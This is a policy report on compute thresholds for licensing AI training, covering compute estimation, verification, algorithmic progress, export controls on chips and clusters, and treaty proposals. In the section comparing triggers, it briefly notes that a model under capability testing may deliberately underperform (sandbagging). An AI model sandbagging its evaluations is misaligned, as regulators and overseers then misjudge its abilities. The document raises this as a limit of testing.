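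Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers because the developer doesn't know it precisely until after the run. The table covers the usual range of utilisation for large runs and adds a larger cluster for comparison.

| Utilisation | 20,000 chips for 90 days | 32,000 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | just under 10^26 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

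Uncertainty about utilisation makes no legal difference for the smaller cluster. Utilisation would have to fall to about 6% for the run to stay under the EU threshold, or rise to 64% for it to cross the American one. For the larger cluster, the American laws would apply at 41% utilisation but not at 40%.

The Commission allows for such errors by accepting any estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. It must document its assumptions, and must still notify the Commission if it learns that the true total is above the threshold. A licensing law would need a rule for that case, because a developer whose chips performed better than expected might discover halfway through a run that it needed a licence.

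The top speed in the formula also has to match the type of number the program uses. An H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both kinds of operation equally. If a developer switched to 8-bit training but kept using the 16-bit speed, it would report about half the compute it used, assuming utilisation stayed the same.

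### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, because a false figure would then have to be consistent with two sets of facts. If the operator of the 20,000 chips declares a model of 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule of 6 gives 6 × 10^25, close to the hardware estimate. If the operator declared only 10 trillion tokens, the rule would give 3 × 10^25, which would mean the cluster had run at only 19% utilisation. Utilisation that low is possible, but it would give a regulator reason to ask for the training logs.

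A developer could still understate both the tokens and the chip hours. To detect this, the regulator needs evidence from someone else. Erben and colleagues suggest cloud companies, whose records of customers' workloads could indicate the size of a run, but they consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission authority to obtain those records. Cloud companies may also object that disclosure would breach customer confidentiality. The method doesn't work for a developer that trains in its own data centre.

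An undeclared run is harder to find because there is no declared figure to check. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks do for account holders, and regulators could keep a register of large clusters and their owners. Protected channels for whistleblowers would help expose both false declarations and undeclared runs, since a run on 20,000 chips for three months involves many employees and suppliers, any of whom could report it.

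Regulators could also infer compute from performance. Larger runs tend to produce better models, so a model that scores unusually well for its declared compute may have used more than its developer declared. But better training methods also raise scores. MIRI estimates that these methods improve threefold each year, so an honest developer using this year's methods could look like one that used three times as much compute with last year's. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs would also look suspicious, though the Commission's rules exclude the larger model's training from the total. High scores are therefore a reason to open an inquiry but weak evidence for a fine.

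Erben and colleagues expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without further legislation or international agreements. These checks would expose a large lie more easily than a small one. A company that claimed 5 × 10^24 operations for the 20,000-chip run would have to explain why its cluster had been almost idle for three months. A company just above a threshold could claim to be just below it and attribute the difference to estimation error.

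### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

Most public counts come from Epoch AI, which applies the same methods to whatever developers disclose about their parameters, data and hardware. Reports differ on how many models it counts above 10^25 FLOP. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gave the number as 12 in April 2026, and its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 a few weeks later. The two figures probably cover different sets of models, since developers are unlikely to have finished 18 more such models in that time. Both figures are second-hand. The higher one fits better with Bertuzzi's report that the EU could expect tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The count also includes older models because the database is cumulative.

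The evidence for 10^26 is less direct. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, arguing that the existing one caught too many models of the previous generation. They estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or tenfold every 17 to 20 months. About 30 models were above 10^25 in May 2026. If the whole field kept growing at that rate, about 30 would be above 10^26 by around the end of 2027. This projection is rough because it assumes that smaller developers increase their spending as fast as the leaders do.

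## How well training compute tracks capability and risk

An accurate count of operations helps a licensing agency only if models above the threshold tend to be more dangerous than models below it. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A lower loss usually brings greater capability, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these relationships is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still consider it the best first filter for general-purpose models.

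### The case for compute

Their argument depends most on the relationship between compute and capability, for which there is now better evidence than in 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Each model gets a number for its capability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty. If the two numbers are equal, the formula predicts a score of 50%. As the gap widens, the predicted score approaches 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute:

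capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods and data, and k for how much capability rises with compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, k averaged 0.168 when using the natural logarithm of compute. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's capability score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a developer still using GPT-4's methods would need roughly 500 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-5.

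Ho and colleagues also relate the scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. By their formula, a tenfold increase in compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long. A single number cannot describe every ability, though. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability score predicted, and worse on one with images.

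Heim and Koessler's other reasons are practical. A developer can estimate compute from its plans before training, when the agency can still require precautions such as protection against theft. The calculation costs almost nothing, and cloud companies can check the result against their own records without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that evades the threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could make a model fail a particular benchmark without making it much less capable.

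Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small firms.

They argue that a crude measure like training compute should trigger inexpensive, reversible duties, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. They want compute to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results to decide most of the safeguards. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its risks before anyone has shown that it causes harm. On this reasoning, an agency could require a developer to apply for a license because its training run is large, but should not refuse the application for that reason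 alone.

### The objections of 2024

The best-known critique, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), argues that compute does not determine capability and that capability does not determine risk. Cohere, a language model developer, published the paper, which draws on a longer essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab.

Cohere also objected that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so regulators might overlook present dangers. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. That objection is now out of date, because the largest training runs have probably exceeded that number, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

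Cohere's main evidence was that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B. The numbers in these names are parameter counts in billions, and parameter count is only one factor in training compute. By the rule that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22.5 times as many tokens. The smaller models were also newer. These comparisons show that methods and data had improved and that a law should not count parameters, but they do not show that extra compute stops helping a developer whose methods stay the same.

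Cohere also cites tasks on which larger models did worse. Heim and Koessler accept this, but reply that performance on some of those tasks recovered when developers scaled up further. Cohere adds that engineers can remove many of a model's weights without hurting its performance. That is a good argument against a threshold based on parameters, but it has little force against one based on operations, because removing weights after training does not change the compute already used.

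The objection that compute tracks risk poorly is harder to answer, because the harm a model does depends on who uses it, what safeguards surround it and how well society can respond. Heim and Koessler agree, and add that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. They argue that a compute threshold, as a first filter, does not have to measure all this, and that biased hiring software or breaches of privacy need separate rules that apply regardless of training compute.

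Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed S.B. 1047, a California bill on large models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous or more so. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, recounts his objection and adds that thresholds could distort research. Developers might choose a model design because it needs fewer operations, or stop training just below the threshold and release a model that makes errors that further training would have prevented. The two lawyers accept that a law needs a clear line, since a test with many qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether it covers them.

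*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, answered the critics soon after the veto. It points out that measuring danger directly would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no catastrophic risk. Large companies could afford the tests, but many start-ups could not. This is a convincing defence of having some filter, but it does not show that a compute threshold will keep selecting the right models as training methods improve.

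### How fast compute requirements fall

Algorithmic progress, which raises b in the formula above, reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because better data has the same effect and may account for most of the reduction.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train by the rule of 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used the same amount of training compute and did substantially better on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI calculates that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

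Broader estimates vary much more. A widely cited 2024 study by Ho and others, based on models from 2012 to 2023, found a threefold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists further estimates of about three- to fourfold, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), based on models from 2023 to 2025, gives the highest estimate. Barnett gives the range as threefold to 60-fold.

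| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, median of its trend lines | 16 times | |
| MIRI, weighted average of the same lines | 60 times | |

The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, while MIRI also includes later improvements, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. MIRI also measures catch-up progress. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and draws a line through them. Developers aiming for a level others have already reached can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, so the compute they need falls faster than it does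 for leading companies. MIRI's median and average both come from these lines, and its own forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

Sparse data widens the gap. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, and about a month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold, a result Epoch AI rightly treats as an artefact. Statistical estimates also depend on which models are used to set k. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 would be 4 if they used only the Llama 2 family, and 20 if they used only Llama 3.1. Developers who train their models to do well on benchmarks also make progress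 look faster than it is.

Progress may have sped up recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.35 units of capability a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year after that, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for acceleration. In simulations without any acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. Larger training runs also raise capability, so neither result by itself shows that the compute needed for a given capability is falling faster.

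### What this does to a fixed threshold

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor each year, the number of years until it falls to a tenth is 1 divided by the base-10 logarithm of that factor. For a factor of 3, this is 1 ÷ 0.477, or about 2.1 years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Fall per year | Time until it takes 10^25 | Time until it takes 10^23 |
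|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 12 months | 3 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A developer in California could therefore match a model trained at today's compute threshold with a tenth of the compute in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or about seven months at the fastest, and the state's law would not apply. The cost of training falls faster than the compute requirement because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in operations per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. If a run costs $70 million now and its compute requirement falls threefold a year, an equally capable model will cost about $4.6 million in two years, which is still more than most people could afford. If the requirement falls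 60-fold a year, the model will cost about $12,000, which a hobbyist could afford.

The same progress makes a low threshold cover models that have become unremarkable. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that Inflection-2 had officially passed 10^25 operations and that GPT-4 was estimated to have done so. Transformer wrote later that year that models like GPT-4 provided little more information about biological weapons than Google did. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 now ranks slightly below GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's cheap small model, and far below GPT-5. The EU would still presume that a model with GPT-4's ability and compute poses systemic risk, although its developer could contest this. Even at threefold annual progress, matching a model that took 10^25 operations in March 2023 would now take less than 2 × 10^23 operations.

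The problem also arises between models of the same age, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. A fivefold difference in training compute can put two equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold. Under the American threshold of 10^26, for example, a run of 3 × 10^26 would be covered and a run of 6 × 10^25 would not.

Some evidence suggests that small developers benefit less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore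 have come from larger runs that made better use of known methods, and a developer restricted to small runs would have gained less. The size of the effect in large models is uncertain because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the study extrapolates the results to 10^23.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect small developers to catch up anyway, because each extra operation helps less than the one before. They use this scaling law:

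loss = 1.7 + 1070 × (training compute)^−0.155

Increasing training compute from 10^22 to 10^23 operations lowers the loss by about 0.125, but going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by only about 0.043. If loss is what matters, models just above and just below a high threshold will become hard to tell apart. But loss may be the wrong measure. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability whatever the starting level. Gundlach and colleagues find that large developers keep their lead for longer on tasks that require several correct steps in a row, such as a cyberattack, but they are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn from their own attempts instead of human text.

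### Reasoning and inference compute

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much and they did not expect it to advance a model's capabilities by whole generations. Reasoning models have weakened the case for that advice. Epoch AI reports that the first of them gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. The American threshold is also ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

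Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer, as do systems that make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the thresholds in the AI Act and Executive Order 14110 ignore this inference compute. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer. In a simple model that Gundlach and colleagues describe, a developer that halves training compute must double the compute for each answer to get the same performance. Cutting training compute to a hundredth would then require a hundred times as much compute for each answer.

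Longer reasoning adds a cost that a company with millions of customers would notice, but someone planning one crime might not. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning per question instead of 1,000. At 2 operations per parameter per token, each answer takes 2 × 10^16 operations, and a thousand answers take 2 × 10^19, about three times as much as Karpathy's $20 training run.

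Nobody has shown that extra reasoning can replace training at a constant rate over such a wide range, and some dangerous projects would need far more than a thousand answers. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses require very large amounts of inference, only large clusters could support them. Transformer proposed adding inference compute to the threshold. But before training, a developer cannot know how much compute its users will later use for answers, or what strangers will do with weights they download.

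### Distilled and specialised models

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a developer could match those figures with a teacher trained using 2 × 10^26 operations, the student would take 6 × 10^24 operations and fall below both the American and the EU threshold. The EU would not add the teacher's training to the student's total. An Arizona bill, HB 4098, would close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

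A distilled model, however, depends on the larger model whose answers it is trained on. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not produce more advanced ones. A compute threshold can therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability even if it misses the models distilled from it. An agency that found such an ability in a large model would have to consider who could train other models on that model's answers, as well as who could obtain its weights.

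Specialised models can stay below the threshold without being distilled from a larger model. Biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. If a law set the threshold for these tools at a hundredth of the general one, many more laboratories could reach it. Researchers also know little about how the tools' abilities grow with compute, and data quality matters more for them than for language models. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold suits biological tools at all.

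US rules set lower compute thresholds for biological models than for general ones. Executive Order 14110 set its biological threshold at a thousandth of its general one, and by mid-2024 one model was estimated to have passed the biological threshold. A Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI uses 10^24 operations for biological models, a tenth of its general threshold. The difference between these ratios suggests that neither is based on a measured relationship between compute and biological danger. A licence that depended on what a tool can design, or on access to data about dangerous pathogens, would track the risk more closely.

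### Other triggers compared

Legislators could use a different measure from the start. The main candidates differ in how much they cost, when their results are available, and how certain those results are.

| Trigger | Cost of measuring | When the answer is known | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very low | Before training | The count is fairly certain, but its link to danger is loose |
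| Capability tests | High | During or after training | Closer to the danger, but tests can miss abilities |
| Number of users | Low for an online service, high for downloadable weights | After release | Clear once counted, but a poor guide to misuse by a few people |
| Type of use | Low for most developers | When someone puts the model to use | Depends on the wording of the law |

Capability tests are the strongest alternative to training compute as a measure of risk. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network measures something much closer to the harm than a count of operations does. But a test can prove only that an ability is present. If a model fails, the testers may have phrased the request badly or given it the wrong tools, and better methods may bring out the ability after release. The developer may choose favourable tests, and the model may deliberately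 underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A regulator can check a reported score only by getting access to the model and repeating the tests.

Timing is a bigger obstacle for a licence to train, because the developer applies before there is a model to test. The agency could rely on forecasts, but Heim and Koessler consider them unreliable and cite wide disagreement among forecasters.

User counts work better than training compute for harms that grow with a model's popularity. If hospitals and banks all depend on one model, its failure could affect millions of people, and the AI Act lists the number of business users among its criteria for systemic risk. But user counts come too late to trigger safeguards against theft before release, and they would miss a dangerous model with ten users. Rules based on type of use can protect people affected by hiring or lending decisions, but they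 would also miss some dangers, because someone using a model to make a weapon will not declare that use.

Researchers have also proposed a measure called effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods. A run of 10^25 operations with methods ten times as efficient as those of a reference year would count as 10^26. This would in principle keep better methods from eroding the threshold, but the regulator would have to measure the efficiency of each developer's private methods, and published estimates of average progress differ by a factor of 20. If a company thought its methods were five times as efficient as last year's and the agency thought they were twenty times as efficient, the company could not tell whether it needed a licence. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

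### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler propose combining the measures, as does Transformer, which would avoid some of these problems. Ansari stresses the gaps in training thresholds but still considers the thresholds a useful first screen. The critics' examples count more against a rule that treats every large model as dangerous than against a compute filter followed by tests. Under the combined approach, if GPT-4 were new today, its developer would have to run tests but could avoid further duties if the tests showed little risk.

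Dangerous models that the filter misses go untested, so those mistakes remain. How serious they are depends on the law's purpose. Compute is a good guide for finding the first model that can, say, help a novice build a biological weapon, because new abilities have usually appeared in the largest general-purpose runs. Stopping everyone else from acquiring the same ability is much harder, because followers need less compute every year. If a test found the ability in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the compute required fell tenfold a year, a follower could get below a threshold of 10^26 in less than four months. If it fell threefold a year, this would take about eight months.

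The law could guard against this by also covering any model that matches the tested capabilities of one above the threshold, as versions of S.B. 1047 did. Transformer calls such a clause "a bit of a fudge", but the EU's power to designate models below its threshold is similar. A developer might discover only after training that the clause covers its model. That is tolerable for a duty to report, because the developer can file late. If the law required permission to train, however, the clause would recreate the Center for AI Policy's problem with exam scores, since the developer would already have trained the model without permission. An agency could instead apply the clause once a test reveals the capability, and require the developer to hold back the model's release.

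## Thresholds on chips, clusters and data centres

A law can attach its threshold to hardware. A developer can understate the size of a training run, but a large run still needs thousands of chips that somebody has to make, sell, install and power. Some rules limit the performance of a single chip, some limit the combined speed of a cluster, and others limit the computing power that a data centre may rent to certain customers.

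### Few makers and visible machines

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the usual reasons for controlling hardware, none of which apply to training code. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and regulators can count operations.

The industry is also unusually concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of those chips. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Governments that supervise these firms can follow new chips from the factory to the buyer. Existing chips are harder to follow, but Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the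 companies that own them, which nobody could do for copies of PyTorch.

### Export licences for single chips

US export controls are an example of hardware licensing. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. An American company can buy and use the same chips in the United States without one.

The controls rate each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Scher and colleagues, who use the same measure in MIRI's draft treaty, give the formula:

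TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula doubles the number. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. On 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is nearly the same, whereas a limit in plain FLOP/s does not adjust for bit length.

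In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which brought a gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, under the controls. By NVIDIA's specifications the card performs about 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285 (660.6 × 8). Gaming cards score this highly because they contain circuits for multiplying matrices, which games use to sharpen images and AI programs use for almost all their computation. The rule excluded chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP was below 4,800. NVIDIA then sold a slower version in China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

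NVIDIA had already designed data-centre chips to fall outside the controls. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but did most AI arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. The 2023 rule closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips that were each below the threshold.

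NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400. It had only 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model (inference). In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence too. A single performance threshold therefore lets manufacturers design chips that fall just below it, and it can miss chips that are poor for training but good for inference.

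A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials previously presumed they would refuse licences to export these chips to China or Macau, but under the rule they decide case by case. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by AMD's specifications, so the government seems to have set the limit to fit existing products. Exporters must still apply for a licence for chips below the thresholds, which only affect how officials treat the application.

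Most of the other conditions concern chip supply or the buyer. The exporter must certify that American customers will not face delays and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's US shipments. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The government expected about 100 more applications a year, and one application can cover many chips.

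Members of Congress have proposed further rules. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included a version in its 2025 defence bill, but the final law left it out. The January rule's conditions on American supply have a similar aim.

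### The speed of a cluster

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold for clusters with a top speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast networking between machines. That speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips counting 16-bit operations, or 50,000 counting 8-bit operations. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at this threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and would reach 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for a training run, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

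A cluster running at half the reporting threshold for speed could still reach 10^26 operations in 58 days, so a speed threshold cannot replace a threshold on total training compute. It does let the government identify operators that could cross the total threshold quickly, before they declare a training run.

MIRI's draft treaty uses a much lower threshold of 16 H100 chips, or other hardware of equal capacity. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach three totals of training compute, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

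| Cluster | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

For 16 chips, Scher and colleagues estimate shorter figures for the first two times, about a week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which together make the cluster 2.5 times as fast. Under either set of assumptions, someone with 16 chips can reach the level at which the draft requires approval, but would need years to reach the level at which it bans training. The cluster threshold therefore supports the ban by making a secret violation very slow.

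The draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would exceed this limit, although they are only about as fast as ten H100s. Countries would have 120 days to move covered clusters into declared facilities and register the chips. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and get approval before moving a chip. Companies could keep ownership of their hardware, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

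Small clusters would be difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and have unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but MIRI's threshold is about 600 times lower. To find clusters too small for satellites to detect reliably, inspectors would depend mainly on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. Missing these clusters would matter because 1,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in a month.

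A national licensing agency has an easier task than a treaty organisation looking for another government's hidden clusters. It can require operators to register, and it can check their declarations against suppliers' sales records. It could also start with the largest clusters, as the executive order did.

### Banned and regulated levels in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing international limits on AI, four of which specify compute thresholds. The four are MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), the policy plan *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others, and Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. Nobody may carry out an activity above its banned level. Above a regulated level, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence, while MIRI's draft would require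 monitoring and, for training runs, approval.

| Proposal | Total compute, regulated | Total compute, banned | Cluster speed, regulated | Cluster speed, banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^22 | 10^24 | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

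Proposed caps on the compute used in a training run differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI would ban new runs larger than 10^24 operations, a level that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded by mid-2025. Miotti and Aguirre would allow licensed runs of up to 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in current American state laws. Different rules can also apply at the same threshold. The executive order required clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s to be reported, while Aguirre would ban them.

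The cluster thresholds also give inspectors different amounts of time to find an undeclared run. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below Aguirre's regulated speed would take about 290 days to reach his regulated total of 10^25 operations, while one just below the limit in *A Narrow Path* would take almost eight years. But the lower limit also covers smaller clusters, starting at about 100 H100s, compared with about 1,000 under Aguirre's plan. Most universities had at most a few hundred AI chips in 2024, according to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. If a university replaced 300 older chips with H100s, it would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* but not under Aguirre's plan.

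Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer total compute as the main trigger, though they also discuss cluster speed. They consider memory bandwidth and the connections between chips useful for later investigations but too complex and variable for a clear threshold. The American export rules, by contrast, have added memory bandwidth. This makes sense for a rule on individual products because manufacturers publish the figure, but it is harder to apply to a cluster, which may contain several kinds of chip and change from month to month.

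### Checks on cloud customers

A company can rent advanced chips from a cloud provider instead of buying them. Executive Order 14110 therefore required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models. California's S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, would have required checks on any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. A 2024 US Senate bill used a data-centre threshold.

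The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials will decide applications case by case.

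The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s. Running at 40% utilisation, those chips would take 39 days to perform 10^24 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies well below the scale of the largest training runs. It counts the combined capacity of data centres that share resources as a single system.

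A data centre's customers can change after it has bought its chips, so the rule also requires a licence if the centre later starts serving covered companies above the threshold. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.

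The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally ends the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the government never enforced. That framework would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and some model weights. It exempted small quantities, up to a TPP of 26.9 million per recipient each year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

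Legally, the November rule controls the chips and what their owners do with them, not the cloud service itself. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the government control remote access directly.

A domestic licensing agency could also use cloud providers' billing records. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40% utilisation. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold, without inspecting the customer's code or data. This would be cheap, but each provider sees only its own records. Spreading training over many sites also weakens any rule based on the size of a single cluster or customer account.

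### Ordinary computing above the threshold

Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters their draft treaty would cover. A weather service would therefore have to declare its supercomputer and accept monitoring, even if it had never trained a language model. The draft would allow different checks for facilities that are unlikely to be used for AI. It would also let inspectors restrict the precision of the arithmetic. This could help because many scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones.

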